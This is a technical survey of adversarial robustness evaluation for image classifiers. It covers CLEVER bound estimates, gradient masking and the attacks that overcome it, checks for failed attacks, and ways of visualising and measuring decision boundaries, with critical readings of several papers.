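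Nobody can check the gradient of a large network at every point of a region, so Weng and colleagues proposed estimating its largest norm from random samples. For each image and target class, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a radius of 5 around the image, computed the gradient norm of the margin at every point, and kept the largest value from each batch. They then fitted a distribution with a finite upper end to the 500 maxima and used that upper end as L. Their CLEVER score is the smaller of the radius and the margin divided by L.

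The CLEVER score estimates a lower bound on the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example, but the estimate can be too high. For ResNet-50 with random target classes, the average score was 0.299 in L2, and the Carlini-Wagner attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.647. For 15% to 25% of images on Inception-v3, depending on the target class, the score was higher than the distance of an adversarial example the attack had already found, which is impossible for a true lower bound. Weng and colleagues point out that most of these excesses were small.

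In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Goodfellow made the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before the image enters a vulnerable network. The rounding hardly changes the images, so the network remains about as vulnerable as before. But a rounded value stays constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER would sample only zeros, treat the margin as constant and give the model the highest possible score.

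CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with a jump does not have. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, which makes the constant finite but huge. He could make the ramps so narrow that random samples would almost never land on one. He added that rounding errors can accidentally have a similar effect, and that CLEVER does not detect when this happens.

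Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they intend the score for a model's designers, who know about any such rounding step and can apply it but compute the gradient as though it were absent. They also point out that CLEVER uses logits, so it avoids the zero gradients that softmax can produce. On a DenseNet with random target classes, masking did not raise the average score, which was 0.356 without any added step and fell to 0.262 with coarse rounding of the colours and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

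This reply answers the counterexample for steps that the designer knows about, and Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. It doesn't help detect masking that nobody has noticed, and the score is still an estimate. CLEVER is best read as a rough indication of how small a perturbation the best attack might need, alongside an upper bound from a strong attack.

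### Random directions

Adding random noise to an image is a much cheaper test, but it reveals very little about the boundary distance. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at L2 distance r, and an experimenter moves the image along a random line. To choose the direction, the experimenter can draw d independent standard normal numbers, one for each pixel value, and divide them by the length of the whole list. When d is large, that length is close to √d. The part of the direction that points straight at the boundary is then z/√d, where z is a single standard normal number. The image reaches the boundary after travelling a distance t for which t|z|/√d = r, so

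t ≈ r√d / |z|.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is 388. The median of |z| is about 0.67, so the median distance to the boundary along a random line is about 575 times the shortest distance. If r is 0.84, the HopSkipJump median for ResNet-50, that median distance is about 480, which is more than the L2 distance of 388 between a completely black image and a completely white one. Most random lines would therefore leave the range of valid pixel values before they reached the boundary.

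A model can therefore withstand any amount of faint random noise on an image and still have an adversarial example very close to that image. The calculation assumes a flat boundary and independent noise in each pixel. Patterned noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, may point much more directly at the boundary. This could be why the Square Attack often succeeded with its first query.

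The same arithmetic explains why HopSkipJump needs so many queries. If the attacker averages B random vectors, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about 0.8√(B/d). Chen and colleagues begin with 100 vectors, which gives a cosine of about 0.02 for a 224 by 224 image. That is ten times the cosine for a single random vector, but the estimated direction is still almost at right angles to the true one.

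*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* uses the distances from an image to the decision boundary in many directions to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. This works because the boundaries around the two kinds of image look different, though the evidence covers only a few attacks.

### Comparing models by distance

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured L∞ distances to the decision boundary for ordinary and defended ImageNet models. They took gradient directions from a surrogate model, Inception-v3, and moved each image along them until the target model's prediction changed. The distances appear to be in brightness steps out of 255. Along the direction from the iterative fast gradient sign method, the average distance was 40.15 for an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 and 54.73 for a version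 trained on adversarial examples from other models. Along the direction from their own attack, the averages were 19.23 and 41.60. The defended version was further from its boundary along all seven directions they tried.

These are upper bounds, and probably loose ones. HopSkipJump's median L∞ distance on ResNet-50 was 0.007, or just under two brightness steps. The defended model's boundary could also seem farther away only because the surrogate's gradient points further from the shortest route to it. If the boundary is flat, the distance along a line grows as the line turns away from that route. Zeng and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.0021 with those of the defended model and 0.016 with those of an ordinary Inception-v4. To show that adversarial training moved the nearest boundary, a researcher would have to run a strong minimum-norm attack directly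 on both versions.

Zeng and colleagues also compared two convolutional networks with two transformers:

| Model | Type | Distance along "natural" directions | Distance along adversarial directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 66.36 | 26.25 |
| Inception-v4 | Convolutional | 68.46 | 33.77 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 83.30 | 26.43 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 81.65 | 23.84 |

They conclude that models are more robust when they are farther from the boundary along the natural directions, and that this explains why transformers are more robust. Along the adversarial directions, however, DeiT-B is the closest of the four models to its boundary, and ViT-B is as close as Inception-v3. The transformers' greater distance along the natural directions would not protect them from an attacker who can find the adversarial ones.

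The word "explains" is also too strong. A greater distance may explain why an attack fails on a particular model, but not why the boundary is where it is. Like the five models that Zheng and colleagues compared, these four differ in more than architecture. The two versions of Inception-ResNet-v2 are better for studying the effect of training because they share an architecture.

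## Is the model robust, or did the attack fail?

An attack can fail on an image because no adversarial example lies within the perturbation budget or because the attack missed one that does. The success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Djilani and colleagues ran LGV, a transfer attack that uses many slight variants of one surrogate, and its success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a form of adversarial training published in 2020. The training probably moved the decision boundary away from many images, but part of the drop may be due to a poorly chosen surrogate. Across the attacks and targets in the study, switching to adversarially trained surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points.

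### How a defence can break gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their robustness below what the designers had claimed.

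A single non-differentiable step is enough to mask a gradient. Take the two-pixel model A from the previous section, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, at the image (1, 0.5), and suppose that a defender first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. As in Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER, the gradient is then zero, so a gradient attack doesn't change the image. But if the attacker lowers both pixels by 0.3, the image becomes (0.7, 0.2) and the model misclassifies it, with f = −0.1. The rounding even reduces the L∞ distance to the boundary from 0.286 to 0.25, because values just below 0.75 round to 0.7 and values just below 0.25 round to 0.2.

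As a remedy, Athalye and colleagues propose Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). As in Weng and colleagues' reply to Goodfellow, the attacker keeps the rounding in the prediction but ignores it when computing the gradient. In the example, this gives the gradient (3, 4), so the attacker knows to lower both pixels. One of the nine defences applied transformations such as JPEG compression to each photograph before classifying it. The strongest versions had kept accuracy above 60% under attack. BPDA, combined with averaging where a transformation was random, reduced their accuracy to 0%.

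Random steps in a defence cause a different problem, because a gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next. Another defence enlarged each photograph by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought that an attack that considered many more combinations would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step of the attack, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Accuracy fell to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs.

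Very long computations can also make a gradient shrink towards zero or grow out of control. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each image before classification, had a claimed accuracy of 46% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% by treating the cleaning step as if it changed nothing when they computed gradients. Saturated outputs, such as the probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 that come from very large logits, are easier to overcome because the attacker can often replace the usual loss with one based on the logits.

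### How a defence can mislead queries

Attackers who only send queries never see the model's gradient, but a defender can make the answers they rely on noisy. The RND defence does this by adding Gaussian noise to each submitted image. Suppose a small change to the image lowers the true margin by 0.01, while the noise randomly shifts each margin the attacker reads up or down by about 0.05. The difference between two readings then has a random error of about 0.07, seven times the change the attacker is looking for. Averaging n readings of each image divides this error by √n. To reduce it to half the true change, the attacker needs 200 readings of each image, or 400 queries for a comparison that would take two without the noise.

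The effects of larger changes are easier to detect. If a change ten times as large lowers the margin by 0.1, two readings of each image are enough. Noise should therefore hurt attacks that estimate gradients from tiny changes more than attacks that try large ones.

The defence AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) alters the scores that the model returns, which can send an attacker's search the wrong way. In a simplified version, the defender reports 3 − m whenever the true margin m is between 1 and 2. A squirrel photograph with a true margin of 1.3 then gets a reported margin of 1.7. If the attacker finds a change that lowers the true margin to 1.2, the reported margin rises to 1.8, and the attacker rejects the change. A change that raises the true margin to 1.4 lowers the reported margin to 1.6, so the attacker accepts it. The predicted label stays "squirrel" throughout, so the decision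 boundary has not moved, and an attack that uses only labels is unaffected.

A query attack can also fail simply because the system resizes or crops images before classifying them. Djilani and colleagues describe a study in which ignoring such preprocessing made attacks about seven times less effective, while attacks that took it into account easily overcame the problem.

### Comparisons that expose a failed attack

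Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking. Each comes from a comparison in which one result should be at least as good as another, and a reversal shows that something is wrong with an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes similar comparisons in a longer checklist.

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. If a black-box attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image, since averages can hide the problem. Suppose a gradient attack succeeds on 50 of 100 images and a black-box attack on 40. These averages look normal, but if the gradient attack failed on 20 of those 40 images, then at least 70 images have an adversarial example within the budget, and the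 gradient attack missed at least 20 of them.

The same reasoning applies when comparing two black-box attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested score-based attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 32/255. NES, which estimates gradients from random samples, succeeded on 79% of the images, while the others reached 100%. Every image therefore had an adversarial example within the budget, so the 21% that NES missed reflect a weakness in the attack rather than robustness in the model. Its success curve would show whether NES got stuck or was just slow.

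Transfer from a surrogate gives another comparison, and it exposed thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences that relied on masking. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. Adversarial images made on an adversarially trained model without the encoding reduced accuracy to 67%, and BPDA then reduced it to 30%. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for adversarial training alone, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

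The transfer result correctly indicated a weakness but greatly underestimated the damage. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), high accuracy under white-box attack with fair accuracy under black-box attack suggests a mixture of masking and real robustness. That fits the thermometer model, since the encoding without adversarial training had 0% accuracy under BPDA. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model, and trying both the undefended version and a strong adversarially trained model.

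Iterative attacks should also beat single-step attacks, because an iterative attacker could at worst take the same single step. If the single step does better, the iterative attack is probably stuck. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of iterations. If the success rate does not rise, this suggests that the attack has converged, but an attack whose gradient is zero from the start also gains nothing from more iterations. The test therefore shows whether an attack has stopped making progress, and the other comparisons are needed to tell whether any adversarial examples remain to be found.

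A larger perturbation budget includes every perturbation in a smaller one, so the attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows, and should eventually approach 100%. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, because every brightness value lies within 0.5 of the middle. A classifier has to give all these grey images the same label, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it can be right on at most 10% of them. If a researcher measures 40% accuracy at that budget, the attack is failing.

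Random search is the crudest check. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more points within the budget. If the model misclassifies any of them for an image on which the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs to be improved. Finding no errors is very weak evidence of robustness, since random directions almost never point towards the nearest part of the decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

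### Defences in *BlackboxBench*

Zheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks against two adversarially trained ResNet models and against RND, with an L∞ budget of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries per image. They also tested the score-based attacks against AAA. Among the label-only attacks, OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA succeeded on about 40% of images, while SFA (the Sign Flip Attack) and RayS succeeded on more than 70% against every defence.

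A tester who ran only OPT would have concluded that these models were almost invulnerable. Noise from RND may partly explain why OPT and Sign-OPT failed, since they estimate gradients from labels, while SFA and RayS use random search. But the noise can't be the only reason, because OPT and Sign-OPT also failed on the adversarially trained models. Both attacks were weak even without any defence. In untargeted attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50, their perturbations remained large after many queries.

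The 70% figure is surprisingly high for targeted attacks on adversarially trained models. In *RobustBlack*, AutoAttack succeeded on fewer than half of the images against one such ResNet-50, even with white-box access and an easier, untargeted goal. The budget there was only about half as large and the models may differ, so the results don't contradict each other. A useful check would be to run a strong white-box attack on the models behind the 70% figure, at the same budget. If RayS beat it, either the models mask their gradients or one of the experiments has an error.

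Against the adversarially trained models, the attacks' success rates fell considerably, but the successful attacks took about as many queries as on the ordinary ResNet-50. Against RND, success rates stayed the same or fell slightly, and the number of queries rose. One would expect this if adversarial training moves the boundary away from many images and RND slows the search. The evidence is not conclusive, because the query counts leave out failed attacks.

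The contrast also depends on the limit of 100,000 queries. Suppose an attack needs 5,000 queries per image without noise and 50,000 with it. At a limit of 100,000, the noise raises the query count but does not change the success rate. At a limit of 10,000, the noise cuts the success rate from 100% to zero and makes the model look highly robust. The noise is useful protection for a system that cuts users off after 10,000 queries, but a researcher cannot infer from this result where the boundary lies.

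AAA reduced the success rates of score-based attacks, and the attacks that succeeded took fewer queries. Zheng and colleagues call it an "ideal lightweight defense method", which seems too generous. They left AAA out of the label-only comparison because it defends only against attacks that use scores. If it doesn't change the predicted labels, the label-only attacks RayS and SFA should work as well as they do on the undefended model. MCG, the strongest score-based attack, uses surrogates and also got through most of the defences, with a success rate only 10% to 15% lower than on the ordinary ResNet-50.

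### Testing the attack on a known error

These comparisons require a second attack that works, but a tester can instead examine the failing attack directly. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each iteration for a single image. If the attack doesn't make progress on most steps, the step size may be too large. They also recommend starting the attack from several random points near the image, and report that using at least ten has worked well in earlier studies.

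A more demanding test is to run the attack on a model with a planted adversarial example, which any competent attack should be able to find. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing new attacks on deliberately broken models. One way to build such a model is to choose a wrong class c and a perturbation d within the budget, and then add

k · d·(x′ − x)

to the logit of c, where x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. At the original image the addition is zero, so the prediction stays the same. At x + d it equals k‖d‖₂². If the true class leads c by 1.3 at that point and d has length 0.5, any k above 1.3/0.25 = 5.2 puts c ahead and creates an error.

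The defence has to stay in place during the test. If it rounds pixel values, the term added to plant an error should take the rounded images as input, and a single query can confirm that the planted error is still there. A gradient attack that the rounding defeats will then fail on the altered model too, so its failure on the original model is no evidence of robustness. Success in the test is less informative than failure, because the added term slopes steadily towards the planted error, and natural errors may be much harder to reach.

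To test a defence that uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the randomness at one value. If the attack still fails, it has a fault unrelated to the randomness. If it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and watch how the success rate changes.

### When every check looks normal

Researchers began to treat the five warning signs as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. The table gives the accuracy under attack for the basic version of PNI. In the last column, the attacker averages 25 gradients at each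 step.

| Budget | No added noise | PNI, ordinary attack | PNI, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

PNI seems to add about five to ten percentage points of robustness against the ordinary attack, but when the attack uses averaged gradients, the noisy models are less robust than the models without noise. The checklist probably missed this because noise interferes with many kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues note that randomised models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. If white-box and black-box attacks both fail for the same reason, comparing them won't reveal the problem.

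Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checks, and warn that some masking could still go undetected. Carlini and colleagues describe their own, longer checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". They put more weight on adaptive attacks, where the tester studies how a particular defence works and designs an attack to defeat it.

If a model passes the checks and withstands a serious adaptive attack, a researcher can be more confident that the measured success rate is close to the true share of images with an adversarial example within the budget. The measured rate is still a lower bound unless a certificate covers the images that the attack failed on at that budget.

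## What can a picture of the decision boundary show?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so a decision boundary in that space cannot be drawn in full on a page. Researchers usually cut a flat, two-dimensional slice through the space and draw the part of the boundary that crosses it. Distances within the slice are true to scale, but everything outside it is missing. Zheng and colleagues used such slices to explain why some images and some models are hard to attack.

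### Decision Surface

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, draw the margin, which they write as S(x), as a landscape. Starting from an image o, they pick two directions, α and β, and compute

V(i, j) = S(o + iα + jβ)

over a grid of values for i and j. The zero contour of this surface is the decision boundary. Earlier landscapes showed the usual loss, which has no single value at the boundary. Zheng and colleagues take α from an attack and choose β at random.

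The two-pixel model A is f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3. At the image (1, 0.5), let the attack direction be α = (−1, −1) and the random direction be β = (−1, 1). The surface is then V(i, j) = 2 − 7i + j. Along α, it reaches zero at i = 2/7. Along β, it reaches zero only at j = −2, which is the point (3, −1.5) and not a valid image.

Both groups observe that the boundary is much closer along the attack direction than along the random one. Nearly any model would produce that picture, because the attack direction was chosen to reach the boundary.

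Comparing two models is more informative. Yu and colleagues plotted the surfaces of ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architecture. On handwritten digits, the ordinary model's surface had sharp peaks and steep slopes. The adversarially trained model's surface was a plateau that stayed above zero out to an L∞ distance of about 0.3, the perturbation budget used in training. An earlier study, *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018), found no clear relation between robustness and the landscape when the axes were the network's parameters instead of its input.

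The slopes depend on the scale of the logits, so only the zero contour is safe to compare between models. Yu and colleagues computed a sharpness score of 22.7 for a small undefended network. When they multiplied the weights and biases of its last layer by 100, the score rose to 109.6. When they divided them by 100 instead, it fell to 0.095. The predicted classes were the same in all three cases.

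Yu and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples result from "neighborhood under-fitting", meaning the model has not learned the right class for points close to its images. This restates the problem, because a model with an adversarial example is by definition wrong at a point close to an image. The surface doesn't show why training left it wrong there.

### dbViz

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues introduced dbViz in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). It needs no attack. The experimenter picks three images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and sets v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁. The horizontal axis runs along v₁. The vertical axis is the part of v₂ at right angles to it:

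v₂ − (v₁·v₂ / v₁·v₁) v₁.

Every point on this plane is an image. The program queries the model at each point of a grid and colours the point by the predicted class.

Each point inside the triangle formed by the three images is a blend of them, such as 50% of the first, 30% of the second and 20% of the third. Its pixel values are weighted averages, so they stay within the valid range. This keeps the slice near real images, although a half-and-half blend looks like a double exposure.

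A slice through random pixel values would probably be a single colour. Somepalli and colleagues give a lemma for models whose output lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L per unit of distance. For a random image with n pixel values, the output is within t of its median with probability at least 1 − L·exp(−2nt²/L²). With n = 150,528, t = 0.1 and L = 10, fewer than one random image in a trillion falls outside that range. For a steeper model with L = 50, the formula gives no guarantee.

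Somepalli and colleagues also computed two scores from these pictures. The reproducibility score is the share of points on which two separately trained models predict the same class, averaged over many planes. The fragmentation score counts the connected regions assigned to a single class. They found that very narrow and very wide networks had few regions, which were similar across training runs. Networks barely large enough to fit their training data had many small regions, which changed between runs.

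### What a slice leaves out

If two photographs differ by 0.35 per pixel value (root mean square), the L2 distance between them is 0.35 × √150,528, or about 136. An L2 budget of 3 covers about 2% of that distance, which is about two points on a picture 100 points wide. An L∞ budget of 0.03 doesn't reach much further in this direction. If even one pixel value differs by 1 between the photographs, the attacker can go only 3% of the way, so almost everything in the picture is out of reach under either budget.

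A boundary that appears in the slice gives an upper bound on the boundary distance, just as an adversarial example does. If no boundary appears near the image, the true distance could still be tiny, because a random plane misses the shortest route to the boundary almost as badly as a random line does. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, a random plane typically meets it at about r√(d/2), where d is the number of dimensions. For 150,528 dimensions, that is about 274 times r. With r = 0.84, the median distance that HopSkipJump found on ResNet-50, the boundary would appear at a distance of about 230, farther away than the other two photographs.

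A plane chosen to pass through three photographs must show some boundary between any two that the model assigns to different classes. This boundary appears whether or not another part of the boundary lies 0.84 away in a direction outside the plane.

### Hard images and fragmented models

Zheng and colleagues used dbViz to investigate why some images take many queries. They labeled the 30% of images that took the most queries on ResNet-50 "hard", the next 30% "medium" and the next 30% "easy", leaving 10% unlabeled. They drew the decision boundaries around selected images. The hard images appeared far from any boundary, while the easy ones appeared close to boundaries or surrounded by several classes.

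Images farther from the boundary quite plausibly require more queries, but the pictures are weak evidence for this. Zheng and colleagues had already formed the hypothesis and chose which images to show, and a slice cannot reveal the nearest boundary point. A stronger test would run a minimum-norm attack on all 1,000 images and compare the distances with the query counts.

Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison between architectures, on a plane through three randomly chosen photographs. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were generally the easiest models to attack, and their slices looked fragmented. The slices of Inception-V3, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 looked simpler and more continuous. They conclude that continuous boundaries are a significant factor in making attacks difficult.

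Five models are too few to support this conclusion. If someone labelled two of the five pictures "fragmented" at random, they would pick the two easiest models one time in ten. The display also shows only the ten of 1,000 classes in which the model is most confident, so it may hide small regions that belong to the others. A different plane might also give a different picture. Comparing the models by Somepalli and colleagues' fragmentation score, averaged over many planes with all 1,000 classes, would be fairer, but the networks would still need to have the same width, since width also affects fragmentation.

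A boundary's fragmentation is also separate from its distance to an image. A linear model such as model A has one straight boundary and no fragments, but an image can still lie arbitrarily close to that boundary. A model could also have hundreds of small regions that all begin well outside the attacker's budget.

### Smaller images

Zheng and colleagues also resized ImageNet photographs and ran untargeted L∞ attacks at each size. Shrinking a photograph makes the model less accurate even without an attack, so for transfer attacks they counted only the increase in errors that the perturbation caused. Attacks were less successful on smaller images. In Decision Surface plots for images 64 and 224 pixels wide, the boundary was farther from the smaller image.

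Their geometric explanation is that a smaller image has fewer pixel values, so the attacker has fewer directions to choose from, and the shortest route to the boundary within those directions can't be shorter than the shortest route overall. They illustrate this with a point on a plane in three-dimensional space. If the nearest part of the boundary lies above the plane, any route to the boundary that stays on the plane is longer.

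The argument is correct if the image, the model and the way of measuring distance all stay the same. Suppose the attacker of model A has to change both pixels by the same amount. Lowering both by 2/7 reaches the boundary. The L∞ distance is 0.286, as before, and the L2 distance is √2 × 2/7 = 0.404, slightly more than the unrestricted 0.4. But an experimenter who treats the pair as a single-pixel image would record an L2 distance of 0.286, and the restriction would seem to have brought the boundary closer. Measuring at a width of 64 pixels instead of 224 shrinks the recorded L2 distance in the same way, by a factor of 3.5.

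The experiment used L∞, which avoids that problem, but resizing causes others. It removes detail, so the attack starts from a different image. If the network takes the small image directly, objects are also 3.5 times smaller than usual relative to its filters. Either change could move the boundary closer or farther away. To isolate the effect of having fewer directions, an experimenter could keep the full-size photographs and allow only perturbations that are constant within square blocks of pixels.

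### Attack paths on a t-SNE plot

t-SNE produces a different kind of picture. It places high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close, and every point appears, but the distances are distorted. Zheng and colleagues used it to trace targeted attacks on ResNet-50 by NES, which sees only scores, and by PGD, which sees gradients. They chose one easy, one medium and one hard image. The NES paths came out as smooth curves, while the PGD paths had loops and crossings. They interpret the curves as a sign that NES moves in stable but imprecise directions, and the loops as PGD's repeated adjustments near the boundary.

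The plot can't support this interpretation, partly because it doesn't show the decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that a projection can place widely separated points at the same spot, so a path that crosses itself on the page may never come near itself in the space of images. A long series of tiny steps also tends to look smooth on a t-SNE plot, because each image's nearest neighbours are the ones just before and after it.

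Zheng and colleagues conclude that PGD succeeds more easily because it has the true gradient. That is surely right, but it follows from how the two attacks work. The cosine between each step and the true gradient would be a direct measurement. Zheng and colleagues appear to have used 15 random vectors per NES step, which would give the estimated gradient a cosine of only about √(15/150,528) = 0.01.

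### Measuring in many directions

A researcher can measure the distance to the boundary in many directions instead of looking at one slice. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) does this. For handwritten digits, it uses 784 random directions at right angles to one another, as many as there are pixels in each image.

Paiton and colleagues found a flaw in this method. The method clips each altered image to the valid pixel range, which changes the direction of the alteration. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are at right angles. In the two-pixel image (1, 0.5), the first pixel is already at full brightness, so clipping turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), and the angle shrinks to 45 degrees. When they checked 100 images of digits, no two of the clipped directions were still at right angles. The measurements therefore covered the space less evenly than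 intended.

Their own method searches for the directions in which the boundary is closest. It first finds the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, then repeatedly finds the smallest one at right angles to all those before it. The search is constrained to valid pixel values, so no clipping is necessary. They found 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images that the models classified correctly when unperturbed.

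The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks when the perturbation is limited to the stated L2 length and to either the first or the tenth direction.

| L2 length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
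| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

For the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.5 is enough to cross the decision boundary for every image, even in the tenth direction, so the nearest error is not isolated. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary is close throughout a large subspace, and they reject the older idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets. Fifty directions are under 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so most directions remain unexamined.

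The result is also weaker on handwritten digits than their claim of consistent trends suggests. A perturbation of length 2 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on the digits to 1.77% in the first direction but only to 93.55% in the tenth. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions.

Paiton and colleagues also measured distances to the boundary along random mixtures of the 50 directions. The distances grew smoothly and slowly as they mixed in more directions. But they left out every line that met the boundary outside the valid pixel range, up to 60% of the lines for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. The average distances may therefore be too low, just as average query counts are too low when they leave out failed attacks.

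Training accounted for most of the differences between models. Ordinary ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 models had very similar distances, while adversarial training increased the distances in both architectures. This is better evidence than the five pictures in *BlackboxBench* because it varies training and architecture separately. However, it covers only two related convolutional networks, so it doesn't show how transformers compare.

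One finding doesn't fit the idea that fragmentation makes a model vulnerable. Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong class lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions. For eight of the ten true classes, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a more even mix of wrong classes than the ordinary one, even though it is the more robust network. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, expected images with several classes nearby to be easier to attack. However, the robust network's boundary points also lie farther from the images, so the counts for the two networks cover neighbourhoods of different sizes.

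### Scores based on the margin

Yu and colleagues proposed a score, ψ, to replace the visual impression of a flat or steep surface:

ψ(x) = 1 / max D(P(x), P(x + δ)), with the maximum taken over all perturbations δ within the budget.

P is a list of class probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two such lists differ. A high ψ means that no perturbation changes the probabilities much. The calculation removes the effect of scale by dividing the logits by their largest absolute value, adding one to each, and dividing the results by their sum. With this step, the small network's score stayed between 57.9 and 59.5 when the last layer was multiplied or divided by 100.

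In one case of gradient masking, the score ψ correctly indicated that a model was not robust. The CIFAR-10 model was defended by defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities. Its accuracy was 72.3% under PGD but 0% under an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Its ψ was 60.5, close to the undefended model's 58.3 and far below the 182.6 of an adversarially trained model.

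Yu and colleagues search for the maximum by gradient ascent, so a search that gets stuck would make ψ too high. The score also varies between their experiments. An undefended ResNet-18 scored 67.9 in one and 110.9 in another, while a ResNet-18 with a mild defence scored 77.8. A small difference in ψ is therefore not good evidence that one model is more robust.

Boundary thickness, from *Boundary Thickness and Robustness in Learning Models* (Yang and colleagues, 2020), measures how gradually a model's prediction shifts from one class to another. Researchers draw a line from an image to an adversarial version of it and measure the length over which the difference between the two classes' probabilities lies in a chosen range, such as 0 to 0.75. Thickness is the average length over many such pairs. Yang and colleagues found that thick boundaries were associated with better robustness, and that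 several common regularisation and data augmentation methods made boundaries thicker.

Thickness depends on confidence as well as on where the boundary lies. Suppose f in model A is the difference between two logits. The two probabilities then differ by tanh(f/2), which reaches 0.75 at f = 1.95. Since f changes by 5 per unit of distance along the shortest route, the thickness is 1.95/5 = 0.39. Multiplying the logits by ten reduces the thickness to 0.039 without moving the boundary. A comparison of thickness between two models should therefore also include their boundary distances.

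### Curvature

The curvature of a line at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. A boundary in many dimensions can curve differently in each direction. For the boundary between classes i and j, let F = z_i − z_j. The curvature along a direction v of length one within the boundary is, apart from its sign,

v·Hv / ‖∇F‖,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F and ∇F is its gradient. Multiplying all the logits by a thousand multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the curvature stays the same. Paiton and colleagues point out that researchers have used several different formulas. One of those they list leaves out the division, and with it the same boundary would seem a thousand times more curved.

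Curvature helps explain how a boundary can be close in many directions at once. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 0.2 from the image. If the boundary is flat, a line from the image at right angles to the shortest route never meets it. If the boundary bends around the image with a radius of 1, that line meets it at a distance of √(2 × 1 × 0.2 − 0.2²) = 0.6.

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary around 50 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than at points between two test images, and more curved within the directions their search had found than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, most noticeably in the directions the search had found. They had to use networks with smooth activation functions, because networks with the common ReLU function are piecewise linear and have no useful second derivative.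 They report that switching to smooth functions had little effect on accuracy.

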